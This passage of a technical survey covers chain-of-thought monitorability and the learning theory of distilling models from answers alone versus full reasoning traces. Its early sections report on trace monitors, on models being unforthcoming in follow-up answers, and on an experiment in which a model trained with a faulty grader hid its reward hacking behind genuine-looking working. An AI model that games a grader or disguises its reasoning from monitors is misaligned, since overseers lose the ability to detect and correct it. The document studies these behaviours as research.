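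In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Access to the trace also increased the benefit of giving the monitor more computing power. OpenAI then asked the models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. The answers alone helped the monitor less than the answers together with the traces behind them, which OpenAI takes as a sign that models are not forthcoming when answering users. This supports OpenAI's case for monitoring raw traces itself, but it also leaves customers who see only outputs much less able to check for themselves.

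OpenAI acknowledges some of the evaluations' weaknesses, including limited realism and the chance that models recognize a test. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, and added a new way to filter out cases where noise might obscure the effect of a hint.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in looped language models, which run their text through the same layers several times before choosing each token. Monitors that saw only a model's actions did much worse than those that could read its trace. In several examples, more loops made the final answer shorter and removed the explanation of how a cue in the prompt had affected it, though the trace still contained that explanation. These examples are illustrations the researchers selected,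 so they don't show how common the pattern is.

Models may also be less able to disguise a trace than an output. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about the trace itself, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Following such instructions is only a rough proxy for hiding misconduct, and OpenAI doesn't know whether models will still struggle to control their traces as they improve.

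### When the output is the better evidence

There is a puzzle in the advantage of traces, because for some kinds of misconduct the output should be enough. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, consider a property $A$ that depends only on the question and the output, such as whether a program merely hard-codes the answers to its tests. Then

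$$I(A;Z\mid X,Y)=0$$

and a perfect monitor that had the question and output would gain nothing from the trace. Real monitors are imperfect, however, and Anwar and colleagues note that the relevant information may be easier to read in the trace than in the output. A confession in plain English is easier to spot than a subtle trick in a long program. Their assumption also excludes questions about the process itself, such as whether a hint changed the model's mind, and the output may not contain the answer to those at all.

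They also prove a limit on how much reading the trace can help a monitor that otherwise sees only the question. The best possible monitor's accuracy can rise by at most $\sqrt{2I(A;Z\mid X)}$, with the information measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the trace carries 0.005 nats about whether the model cheated, accuracy can rise by no more than 10 percentage points. To help detect a property of the output, the trace must carry information about the output, but that alone isn't enough, because the information could concern something harmless, such as the output's wording.

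In one of their experiments, the trace was misleading. They trained a 7B Qwen model on hard mathematics problems with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number as correct, and hinted at the loophole in the prompt. The model learned to write working that looked genuine, including correct intermediate steps, and then give a negative answer, even though nothing in the training penalized traces that revealed the cheating. A monitor that read only the question and the trace became much less accurate, but anyone who knew about the loophole could have suspected the negative answers immediately.

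Adding a reward for traces that help predict the output kept the monitor accurate, and in this experiment the model never started using the cheat. An outsider who relies on trace inversion can't train the teacher with that reward. The inversion model would probably produce plausible reasoning for the negative answers too, because it learned from a surrogate that was trying to solve the problems it was given.

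## How many more examples answers alone require

An imitator who can't recover the teacher's traces can still collect more answers, and learning theory gives some idea of how many more are needed. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the model that most of the recent work uses. It treats a language model as a next-token generator, a function $f$ that takes any string of tokens and returns one more. Given a question $x$, the generator runs in the usual token-by-token loop for $T$ steps, producing $z_1,\dots,z_T$. The last token, $z_T$, is the answer, and the tokens before it are the working. The generator is deterministic, and for simplicity the only tokens are 0 and 1, so every question has a yes-or-no answer.

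The learner knows a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate generators, one of which is the teacher, and receives $m$ random questions. For each question $x$, it sees only $z_T$ in answer-only data and all $T$ tokens in full-trace data. In both cases, it is tested on predicting $z_T$ for new questions. The sample complexity is the smallest $m$ that keeps the error at or below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, whichever candidate is the teacher and however the questions are distributed.

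A learner with answer-only data can search $\mathcal F$ for a generator whose own traces end in the right answers, which is roughly what STaR and R1-Zero do. The theory also allows it unlimited computing time. A proof that a given number of answer-only examples is too few therefore applies to learners that find their own intermediate steps as well as to those that go straight from question to answer.

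### When the list of candidates is finite

If $\mathcal F$ is finite, the learner can pick any candidate that gets every training answer right. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions passes $m$ random tests with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Adding this up over all the candidates gives at most $|\mathcal F|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which is below $\delta$ once

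$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln|\mathcal F|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With a million candidates, about 1,700 answers are enough for 1% error with 95% confidence, the same guarantee that traces give. The trace length doesn't appear in the formula because running a candidate for longer doesn't create more candidates.

The number of short programs is limited, so a learner who sees only answers could in principle identify one from a number of answers roughly proportional to the program's length, even if the program runs for millions of steps. But Joshi and colleagues point out that finding the program may take an infeasible amount of computation.

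The formula technically applies to real networks too, since a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. But a model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each could be any of $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ candidates, so the formula requires nearly 8 trillion examples. Counting candidates is not very informative for a class that large, so theorists usually measure the class's flexibility instead.

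### VC dimension

The standard measure is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class of yes-or-no rules shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs, some rule in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

Rules of the form "yes if the number is at least $a$" have VC dimension 1, even though there are infinitely many of them. They can label a single number either way. For example, 5 is labeled yes when $a=3$ and no when $a=7$. But they can't label two numbers freely, because no rule of this form labels the smaller number yes and the larger one no. Rules of the form "yes if the number is between $a$ and $b$" have VC dimension 2, because they can label any two numbers freely but can't label three numbers, in increasing order, yes, no, yes.

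For a class with VC dimension $d$, the number of examples needed is proportional to

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

A next-token generator over 0 and 1 is a yes-or-no rule about strings, so $\mathcal F$ has a VC dimension. With answer-only data, the learner works with a different class, the rules that map a question to its final token after $T$ steps. How many more examples the learner needs depends on how much larger that class's VC dimension can be.

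### Counting the hidden strings

Joshi and colleagues use a counting argument to bound how many examples are needed to learn from answers alone. Sauer's lemma limits a class of VC dimension $d$ to at most $(en/d)^d$ different labellings of $n$ inputs when $n\ge d$.

With full-trace data, $m$ examples contain $mT$ known strings, one for each step of each trace. Whether a candidate fits the data depends only on the tokens it produces after those strings, so the candidates can behave in at most

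$$\left(\frac{e\,mT}{d}\right)^d$$

different ways. To shatter $m$ examples a class needs $2^m$ behaviours, and solving for $m$ gives a limit of order $d\log T$.

With answers alone, nobody knows which strings the teacher passed through. Each question could lead to any of nearly $2^T$ unfinished traces, so the count has to allow for the candidates' behaviour on all of them:

$$\left(\frac{e\,m\,2^T}{d}\right)^d$$

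Taking the logarithm turns $2^T$ into $T$ and gives a limit of order $dT$. For $d=10$ and $T=1{,}000$, the two inequalities limit the VC dimension to at most 153 with traces and 10,114 with answers alone.

### A class that needs thousands of answers

The upper bound of 10,114 examples might be higher than necessary, so Joshi and colleagues constructed classes that require close to that many. For any $d$ and $T$, they give a class of VC dimension $d$ and a distribution of questions. If a learner has fewer than $dT/2$ answer-only examples, then whatever its method, some teacher in the class leaves it with at least 25% error, with probability at least 0.8. For $d=10$ and $T=1{,}000$, this applies to any learner with fewer than 5,000 examples.

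In that case there are 10,000 possible questions, in ten groups of 1,000, and their answers form an arbitrary hidden string of 10,000 bits. For any question, the generator first writes out the answers to the first 999 questions in the same group, then answers the question it was asked.

An answer without its trace gives the learner one bit and no information about any other question. If all the questions are equally likely, 5,000 random draws cover about 3,900 different ones, because some come up more than once. The learner has to guess the other 6,100 and gets half of them wrong, for an error of about 30%. With traces, one example from each group reveals 9,990 of the 10,000 answers, and it takes about 29 random examples on average to include every group.

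The next-token rule is simple despite the long hidden string, because the generator checks its earlier tokens and outputs 0 if any of them is wrong. If two unfinished traces come from the same group and one is longer, a generator can output 1 after the longer one only if its hidden string matches every bit there, including the bit in the position just after the shorter one ends. The labels of the two strings therefore aren't independent. The other cases work out similarly, so a shattered set can include only one string per group, or ten in all.

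The example is contrived, because no real model's working on one problem includes the answers to 999 others. It proves that hiding the trace can multiply the number of examples needed by roughly $T$, but the increase might be much smaller for a more natural class.

### Every rate from constant to linear

In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (April 2026), Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran showed that almost anything in between can happen. They start with a simpler class than Joshi and colleagues'. Each generator has an infinite hidden string of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of that string, the generator outputs the next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. As a class of next-token rules, it has VC dimension 1.

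After $T$ steps the VC dimension is $T$. This can be shown with $T$ questions, which are a single 0, two 0s, and so on up to $T$ 0s, and hidden strings that begin with $T$ zeros. A generator that starts from $j$ zeros reaches bit $j+T$ of its string after $T$ steps, so each question leads to a different bit. For every combination of values of these $T$ bits, some hidden string has those values.

Hanneke and colleagues then fix a set of positions and allow each hidden string to have 1s only at those positions, all shifted by the same amount. The VC dimension after $T$ steps becomes the largest number of allowed positions that fit within a stretch of length $T$. At $T=1{,}000$, it is 31 if the positions are the perfect squares and 10 if they are the powers of two. By choosing the positions, and combining copies of the class where necessary, they can produce essentially any growth rate from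 constant to linear, as long as it never decreases and doubling $T$ never more than doubles it.

They also proved that no single dimension can both identify all the classes with slower-than-linear growth and supply a useful bound for each. So there is no general counterpart to the VC dimension that someone could compute for the next-token rule to find out how many more examples learning will require when the traces are hidden.

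With full-trace data, the number of examples needed does not depend on $T$ for any class of finite VC dimension. The bound from Joshi and colleagues had a factor of $\log T$, which Hanneke and colleagues removed. The generator uses the same rule at every step, so a longer trace provides more observations of that rule. If each step had its own rule, as in an earlier model by Malach, the number of examples would grow with $T$ even with full traces.

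### Later results with traces

The April bound had an extra factor that could be exponential in $d$. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removed it in July, showing that learning to reproduce a whole trace with every token correct takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict one token. But Li's method has to build a graph of all the traces the candidates could produce, and rebuild it for every new question, so nobody could use it in practice.

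*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) later gave a much simpler method, which trains several generators, each on a random resample of the data, and chooses every token by majority vote. The number of generators is about $\log_2(2T/\delta)$, or 16 for a trace of 1,000 tokens and 95% confidence. A single generator that fits all its training traces can still need $\log T$ times as many examples, because one error anywhere in a long trace is enough to make it fail. Different generators tend to make errors at different steps, so the majority can be right at every step even when no single generator is. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the method matches Li's optimal rate, and for larger vocabularies it is off by at most the logarithm of the vocabulary's size.

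*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies a version of the problem without random samples. An adversary chooses the questions one at a time, the learner answers each before seeing the correct response, and the score is the total number of mistakes. The relevant measure is the Littlestone dimension, $L$, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner of the next-token rule.

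With traces, the learner makes at most $L$ mistakes, however long the traces are, where $L$ is the Littlestone dimension of the initial set of candidates. The learner keeps the candidates that fit everything so far and predicts the trace that would leave the set with the highest Littlestone dimension if it were correct. Each mistake then lowers the dimension of the remaining set by at least one. With answers alone, the number of mistakes can grow with the trace length $T$, but only logarithmically.

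| Assumption about the next-token rule | Quantity | With traces | With answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite class | Examples | At most about $\log\lvert\mathcal F\rvert$ | At most about $\log\lvert\mathcal F\rvert$ |
| VC dimension $d$ | Examples | At most about $d$ | At most about $dT$, with nearly every slower rate possible |
| Littlestone dimension $L$ | Mistakes | At most $L$ | At most about $L\log(LT)$, with nearly every slower rate possible |

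The logarithmic limit is good news for a learner without traces, but it applies to fewer classes. It excludes even the simple threshold rules above, which have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. Traces also don't always help. For generators that apply a linear threshold to the last $d$ bits, Doron-Arad and colleagues found that a learner can't avoid making a number of mistakes proportional to $d^2$, with or without traces.

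### When the generator samples its tokens

Real models draw their tokens at random, so even a full trace is only one sample of what the teacher might have written. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, an August paper by the same three researchers, studies this case. The learner has to estimate the probability that the last token is 1, and $\varepsilon$ is now the average KL divergence between the estimate and the true probability.

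Learning from answers alone can take up to about $T/\varepsilon$ times as many examples as learning from traces, allowing for a small difference in the accuracy required of the two. Some classes reach that limit. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=10{,}000$, it would be about a million times as many.

A more natural class has a far smaller gap. Suppose the probability of the next token is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the last $d$ tokens, a very simplified version of what a language model computes. When $T=d^2$, learning takes at most about $d/\varepsilon$ examples with traces and about $d^2/\varepsilon$ with answers alone, leaving out logarithmic factors. With $d=100$, the trace is again 10,000 tokens long, but the bound for answers alone is only about 100 times as large as the bound for traces. For finite classes, the guarantee is again the same with or without traces. After $n$ examples,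 the average error is at most $\log(|\mathcal F|+1)/n$.

### How much one trace is worth

So far the gap has come from the length of the trace. But even when that length is fixed and the class is finite, a trace can also be more informative than an answer because it makes wrong candidates easier to detect.

A wrong candidate procedure for deciding whether 8.9 or 8.10 is larger might compare the digits after the point as whole numbers. It would rank 8.25 above 8.3, because 25 is more than 3, but it would correctly rank 8.35 above 8.2. An answer rules the procedure out only on questions like the first. Its trace reveals the error on both, because it never rewrites 8.3 as 8.30 or 8.2 as 8.20.

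Altabaa and colleagues measure this advantage with what they call CoT information. For each candidate $h$ whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, they take the probability that $h$ matches the teacher's trace and answer on a random question. The CoT information comes from the candidate that is hardest to tell apart from the teacher:

$$I(\varepsilon)=\inf_{h:\ \mathrm{error}(h)>\varepsilon}\ -\ln\Pr_x\big[h\text{ matches the teacher's trace and answer on }x\big]$$

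Each wrong candidate then passes $m$ random examples with probability at most $e^{-mI}$, and the argument for finite classes goes through as before, with $I$ in place of $\varepsilon$:

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln|\mathcal F|+\ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

Suppose $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the closest wrong candidate matches both the trace and the answer on half of all questions. Then $I=-\ln 0.5\approx 0.69$, and the bound falls by a factor of about 69, from about 1,700 examples to 25 for the million candidates above. Such a candidate, if it gives the wrong answer on 1% of questions, has a 90% chance of passing ten answer-only examples but only a 0.1% chance of passing ten with traces.

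This is consistent with the earlier result that finite classes have the same guarantee with or without traces, because that guarantee has to hold in the worst case, where the trace is useless. If the trace has nothing to do with the answer, $I$ is about the same as $\varepsilon$ and the bound hardly changes. At the other extreme, if any single trace reveals the teacher's whole procedure, $I$ is infinite and one example is enough.

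Altabaa and colleagues also proved a lower bound. With fewer than $\ln(1/\delta)/I$ examples, the probability is at least $\delta$ that some candidate with more than $\varepsilon$ error still fits all the data. So the improvement from $\varepsilon$ to $I$ isn't just an artifact of the proof technique.

### Two simulations

They then tested the predictions on two classes small enough for a computer to check every candidate. One consists of finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move from state to state, and accept the string if they end in a particular state. The trace is the list of states the machine visited, and the answer is whether it accepted. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that learning the machine without error would take about 600 times fewer examples with traces. In repeated trials, the learner with traces needed between 100 and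 1,000 times fewer.

The other class applies a linear threshold to the last eight bits, with each weight equal to −1, 0 or 1, and runs for 16 steps. For this class, the theory predicted a sixfold reduction in the number of examples needed, and the simulation showed a roughly fivefold reduction.

The predictions were good in both cases, but the savings differed by a factor of about a hundred, so neither figure is a sensible guess for a language model. Some of the difference arises because an automaton's answer, whether it accepted a string, is a single bit, while the list of states shows many of the machine's transitions directly. Traces were even more useful for longer strings, because the machine passed through more of its transitions in each example.

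Altabaa and colleagues also tried showing the learner only the first part of each list of states. The benefit rose with each extra state but soon began to level off. This is encouraging for an imitator with partial traces, and it is at least consistent with how much of the benefit of full traces remained when Griot and colleagues compressed them. But the comparison is loose, because a summary drops details throughout the trace instead of cutting off its end.

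### Traces that the student can't reproduce

All these results assume that some candidate matches the teacher exactly. Without that assumption, learning from traces can be worse than learning from answers alone. Suppose that one candidate gets every answer right, but no candidate can reproduce the teacher's trace on any question. A learner that minimizes errors in the trace then rates every candidate equally bad and has no reason to choose the one with the right answers, while a learner that used only the answers would find it.

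Altabaa and colleagues' version of the theory for this case replaces $I$ with a quantity that can fall to zero. This fits the suggestion that students learn better from traces in a familiar style, though a real student would rarely be as badly mismatched as the one in this example. It also means a full trace from a very different model could teach a student less than its length suggests.

### From the theory to real students

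The main results assume that each question has one correct answer, a single token long. Hanneke and colleagues note that this assumption is reasonable for yes-or-no questions but not for proving theorems, since a theorem can have many valid proofs. A learner that sees one proof shouldn't conclude that the others are wrong. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) allows for several correct answers by assuming that the learner knows a class of possible rules for judging answers, instead of a class of possible teachers. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to demonstrations that aren't the best possible.

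Assuming a one-token answer also overstates the difficulty an imitator usually faces, because worked solutions and summaries contain some of the steps. Hanneke and colleagues leave longer answers to future work.

For distillation, the most important assumption is that the learner starts with no preference among the candidates. A student model has already read a huge amount of text, including many worked solutions, and has learned to favour some procedures over others. If that training has in effect narrowed the choice to a million procedures, then by the formula for finite classes about 1,700 answers are enough for 1% error, however long the hidden traces are. This may be why Griot and colleagues' students did so well on answers alone, even though their teachers' traces were long enough for an enormous gap between learning with and without them to be possible under the worst-case theory.

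Prior training helps much less if the teacher uses a technique the student has never seen. The right procedure then isn't among those the training favours, so the student has to search a far larger class, where seeing the missing steps could again save many examples. A provider's newest capabilities are the most likely to involve such techniques, so the theory supports the labs' case more strongly for them than for ordinary school mathematics.

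## How much more computation answers alone require

With a million candidate procedures, about 1,700 answers are enough to identify a good one, and a computer can easily check every candidate. Many classes of procedures have far more candidates than anyone could check, so a learner can have enough answers to identify a good procedure but no practical way to find it.

### Finding ten hidden bits

Suppose each question is a string of 30 random bits. The answer is the parity of ten particular bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner doesn't know which ten bits they are, and there are 30,045,015 ways to choose them.

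The learner needs few examples. Any two of these subsets give the same answer on exactly half of all questions, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong subsets. After 30 examples, the chance that any wrong subset remains is under 3%.

Now suppose the teacher also shows a trace that lists the running parity after each hidden bit, always in the same order. If the running parity changes at the fourth entry, the fourth hidden bit was 1, and if it stays the same, the bit was 0. The learner can compare that value with the bit at each of the 30 positions and keep the position that matches in every example. Repeating this for all ten hidden bits means testing 300 positions in all, and 15 examples are nearly always enough. The trace only halves the number of examples, but it cuts the number of possibilities to check by a factor of about 100,000.

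A better method can also solve the problem quickly from answers alone. Let $s_j$ be 1 if position $j$ is one of the ten and 0 if it isn't. Each example then gives an equation:

$$s_1x_1+s_2x_2+\dots+s_{30}x_{30}\equiv y \pmod 2$$

Thirty independent equations determine all 30 unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations by subtracting one from another, finds the unknowns in roughly $30^3$ operations.

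| Method | What the learner sees | Random examples | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every subset | Answers | About 30 | Up to 30,045,015 subsets |
| Gaussian elimination | Answers | About 32 | About 27,000 operations |
| Match each step to a bit | Running parities | About 15 | 300 positions |

So the number of examples is a poor guide to the amount of computation, and a task that one method fails at may be easy for another. Calling a task computationally hard is a much stronger claim than saying that one method fails, because it means no efficient method exists.

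Parity may be hard in that stronger sense if some of the answers are wrong. With one answer in ten flipped, a set of 30 equations is entirely correct about 4% of the time, so the learner can keep trying new sets. With 500 bits, the chance falls to roughly 1 in $10^{23}$. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn large parities with noise, and cryptographers design systems on the assumption that none exists.

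### Training a network on parity

Language models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the average error. On parity, this direction is almost impossible to detect, because even a network that has found nine of the ten hidden bits does no better than chance.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, use an earlier bound on how much the gradient depends on the target. If the target could be any of $N$ parities, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most $1/\sqrt N$ of the size of the model's own gradients. For a parity of 32 hidden bits out of 64, that fraction is less than a billionth.

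They then trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 examples of this size. The traces gave the parities of pairs of hidden bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the full set. A model trained on answers alone learned nothing. Its output stayed near zero, midway between the two possible answers, and adding layers didn't help. Gaussian elimination would have needed about 66 random examples.

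Kim and Suzuki's model solved the task when they trained it on the traces with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier steps while the model learns each new one. Supervised fine-tuning on full traces works this way too. Another model had the same correct steps as targets but had to build on its own earlier steps during training. Its early mistakes spoiled the later steps, and it never got the final answer right more often than chance. It succeeded once the researchers added a check that switched off the later steps until the earlier ones carried useful information.

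Kim and Suzuki also proved that a single gradient update can be enough with teacher forcing. However, one layer of the network in the proof already computes the parity of a pair of bits, so the network only has to learn which positions to combine.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, had earlier proved a similar result for a simple recurrent network. The number of gradient updates the network needs to learn the parity of half the bits in a string grows polynomially with the string's length if it trains on the intermediate parities, and exponentially if it doesn't. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model. It learned the task easily with the intermediate steps, but without them it had learned nothing about 32-bit strings after more than two million updates.

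The exponential result applies only to full gradient descent, which averages over all the data at each update. Wies and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parity efficiently when its starting weights are specially designed. A neural network can therefore learn parity from answers alone in principle, but ordinary training doesn't seem to achieve this.

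Their positive result extends beyond parity to any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. The network can learn such a function efficiently if the training data includes enough intermediate steps. Small errors at each step needn't ruin the answer, because the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates at each step. A thousand steps that each fail once in 100,000 attempts give at most 1% error.

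### Parity and outcome rewards

Reinforcement learning from answers has the same problem. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) finds that outcome rewards are enough when partly correct reasoning already improves the chance of a right answer. To compute the parity of a 30-bit string, a model might scan the string and decide whether to count or ignore each bit. One wrong decision leaves the answer with only an even chance of being right, even if the other 29 are correct. A nearly correct attempt then earns the same average reward as a mostly wrong one, and learning may take exponential time. In ordinary mathematics, a correct first line of algebra usually makes the right answer more likely, which helps explain how R1-Zero could learn so much from final answers.

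Showing a model part of a correct trace can help when it almost never earns a reward. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) studies a chain of small parity problems on which fine-tuning followed by standard reinforcement learning fails. If each of 20 links were a coin toss, a model would complete the chain about once in a million attempts. If it is shown the correct trace up to the last link, it has only one link to guess and earns rewards often.

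An imitator may also have many answers but few traces. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) models a similar situation by training on a mixture of parity answers without steps and sequences that show the steps, then applying STaR, GRPO or a related algorithm. In both papers, reinforcement learning can build on some correct steps.

### A task with no efficient answer-only learner

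The failures described so far concern particular training methods. Joshi and colleagues proved a stronger result for generators that apply a linear threshold to the last $d$ bits of the text. Using the same weights at every step, such a generator multiplies each bit by its weight, adds a constant $b$, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero.

With traces, the weights are easy to find. Suppose $d=3$ and a trace has a 1 after the bits 1, 0, 1 and a 0 after the bits 0, 1, 1. Then

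$$w_1+w_3+b\ge 0,\qquad w_2+w_3+b<0$$

Each token in a trace adds one inequality, so a thousand traces of a thousand tokens each give a million inequalities in $d+1$ unknowns. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, solves such systems in polynomial time.

With answers alone, the learner doesn't know which bits belong in the inequalities. A number of answers roughly proportional to $d^2$ gives it enough examples for any trace length. But Joshi and colleagues proved that if constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, no polynomial-time method can learn every generator in the class from answers, even to an error rate of, say, 49%.

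A constant-depth threshold circuit is a network of linear threshold units whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. Joshi and colleagues showed that one threshold rule, reused at every step, can simulate any such circuit after a fixed re-encoding of the input. An algorithm that efficiently learns the reused rule from answers alone would therefore also efficiently learn the circuits.

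Cryptography gives a reason to think the circuits are hard to learn. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a bit, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore make unlimited training examples, with the encrypted bit as the question and the original bit as the answer. If the decryption function fits in a small threshold circuit, anyone who could learn such circuits from examples could read other people's messages.

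Any of several standard assumptions is enough for the theorem:

- Inverting RSA encryption, recognizing quadratic residues (numbers that are squares in modular arithmetic) or factoring Blum integers (products of two primes of a certain form) is hard.
- The decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption holds, which underlies many methods of exchanging keys.
- Finding the unique shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, is hard.
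- Refuting random K-SAT formulas, which means certifying that no assignment of true and false satisfies them, is hard.
- Local pseudorandom generators exist, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, with each output bit depending on only a few input bits.

A large quantum computer would break RSA and Diffie-Hellman, but nobody knows an efficient quantum attack on the lattice problem.

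In October, *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) weakened the assumption further. In the original construction, the number of weights grew exponentially with the circuit's depth, so it covered only circuits of constant depth. In the new one, the number grows at most quadratically with the size of the circuit and input, whatever the depth. The hardness result then requires only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), which almost all of modern cryptography also depends on.

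The construction uses Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same difference. In the set 1, 2, 5, 7, for example, the six differences are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Under a reused rule, the weight for an earlier token depends on how far back it is. If the circuit's units write their outputs at positions from a Sidon set, no two connections between units span the same distance, so each connection can have its own weight.

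Magen and colleagues also trained a single reused neuron to copy an image classifier from traces of its internal activations, without access to its weights. The neuron's predictions matched the classifier's on about 99% of test images. The traces contained far more than a provider would show a user, but the experiment demonstrates how simple a learner can be when it is given every step.

Answers can be hard to learn from even when the hidden traces are short. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) proved this for traces whose length grows only slightly faster than $\log d$, under a strong assumption about lattice problems.

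In their August paper, Doron-Arad and colleagues found the same divide when the generator samples its tokens. With full traces, fitting a logistic generator is a convex problem, so an optimizer can't get stuck in a poor local solution, and the learner finishes in polynomial time. With answers alone, an efficient learner could also learn parity with noise. The hidden steps in their construction test whether at least one of the relevant bits is 1, then at least two, and so on. The last step alternately adds and subtracts the results. If three bits are 1, the total is $1-1+1-0+\dots=1$, so the parity is odd. A learner can read the count from the trace but gets only its noisy parity from the answer.

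### What this means for rebuilding traces

Hardness of learning also limits trace recovery. Suppose a program could take questions and answers from any of Joshi and colleagues' threshold generators and efficiently write a trace for each question. Suppose too that every trace ended in the right answer and that a single generator in the class could have produced them all. Someone with only answers could then learn the task in four steps:

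1. Collect enough questions and answers, which takes a number roughly proportional to $d^2$.
2. Run the program to write the traces.
3. Use linear programming to find a generator that produces those traces.
4. Use that generator to answer new questions.

The generator from step 3 gets every training answer right, and with that many examples, any generator in the class that does so is very likely to be accurate on new questions. Every step is efficient, so the procedure would be an efficient answer-only learner. The theorem rules out such a learner, so the program can't exist under the same cryptographic assumptions.

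The argument doesn't require the rebuilt traces to match the teacher's. Inventing a different set of traces that all follow one rule would be just as hard, so the result is relevant even to an imitator trying to learn only the skill.

This argument does not rule out a program whose traces reach the right answers but follow no common rule, because linear programming would then find contradictory inequalities. Phan and colleagues' second model did something similar when it added the correct answer after working that led to a different one. The argument also does not rule out a program that rebuilds most traces correctly and gets a few wrong, though such a program might be much more useful.

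Trace inversion also has advantages that the theorem excludes. Its inversion model trains on a surrogate's real traces, which may follow rules similar to the teacher's. Prior training and the steps shown in worked solutions also narrow the search and reduce the number of examples needed.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, implying that every efficient method fails for some teacher and some distribution of questions. The proof uses teachers that can compute cryptographic functions. Joshi, Magen and colleagues acknowledge that people often criticize such results for not reflecting the difficulty of real problems. School algebra, for example, isn't designed to hide its method. But a technique that neither the surrogate nor the student has seen could be impractical to reconstruct, even with unlimited answers and a great deal of computing power.

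### Mixing traces from several teachers

An imitator who can't get enough traces from one model might pool traces from several. Joshi, Magen and colleagues studied this case, assuming that all the teachers give the same correct answers by different valid steps. They found that a mixture of traces can be as hard to learn from as answers alone, even though traces from any one teacher, covering all kinds of question, would make the task easy.

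Traces from just two teachers can teach a student nothing beyond the answers, even if every trace is labeled with who wrote it. In the proof, both teachers compute the same decryption function. Ann's working is entirely predictable when the answer is 1, and Bob's when the answer is 0. The dataset contains Ann's traces only for questions with the answer 1, and Bob's only for questions with the answer 0, so a student who knew the answers could have written every trace in it.

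The student can still learn to imitate each teacher on that teacher's share of the questions. For a new question it can then write two candidate traces, one of which will nearly always be right, but it can't tell which. A way of checking answers would let it pick the right one, and Joshi, Magen and colleagues suggest that such a set of candidates is a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

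In their other hard case, each question goes to a teacher at random, so there is no such split, but the traces aren't labeled by teacher. Each teacher's working contains exactly one 1 when the answer is 1, and only 0s when the answer is 0. The teachers list the same entries in shifted orders, so in the mixture the 1 appears in a random place. Again, a student could have produced traces like these from the answers. Sorting the traces by teacher would make the task easy, but no efficient method can sort them. The proof requires the number of teachers to grow slowly with the size of the problem, though the researchers conjecture that two would be enough.

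A student that can choose its questions does much better. In their algorithm, the student already has the answers to a large set of questions and asks one teacher for traces on a small batch. It trains on the batch, tests itself on the full set, and gives more weight to the questions it got wrong when choosing the next batch. A different teacher can write the traces for each batch. The final predictor is a weighted vote of the models from all the rounds, a technique called boosting. Each model only needs to reach an error of at most 25% on the current weighting, so the number of traces per teacher doesn't depend on how accurate the final predictor must be. An imitator with a small quota on each of several services could use a similar approach if the services showed their traces.

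Mixed traces aren't always a problem. In the parity task, suppose each trace takes the ten hidden bits in a different order, which allows 3,628,800 possible teachers. Comparing consecutive running parities still reveals the values of the ten bits, in scrambled order. The number of 1s among them tends to be higher when any particular hidden bit is 1 and is unrelated to the other 20 bits, so simple correlations identify the hidden positions. Joshi, Magen and colleagues proved that a correlation-based method works even with noise and an adversary choosing the order for each example. The transformers they trained on noiseless shuffled traces also learned the task, and the amount of data required grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden bits.

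## Whether the advantage of real traces survives further training

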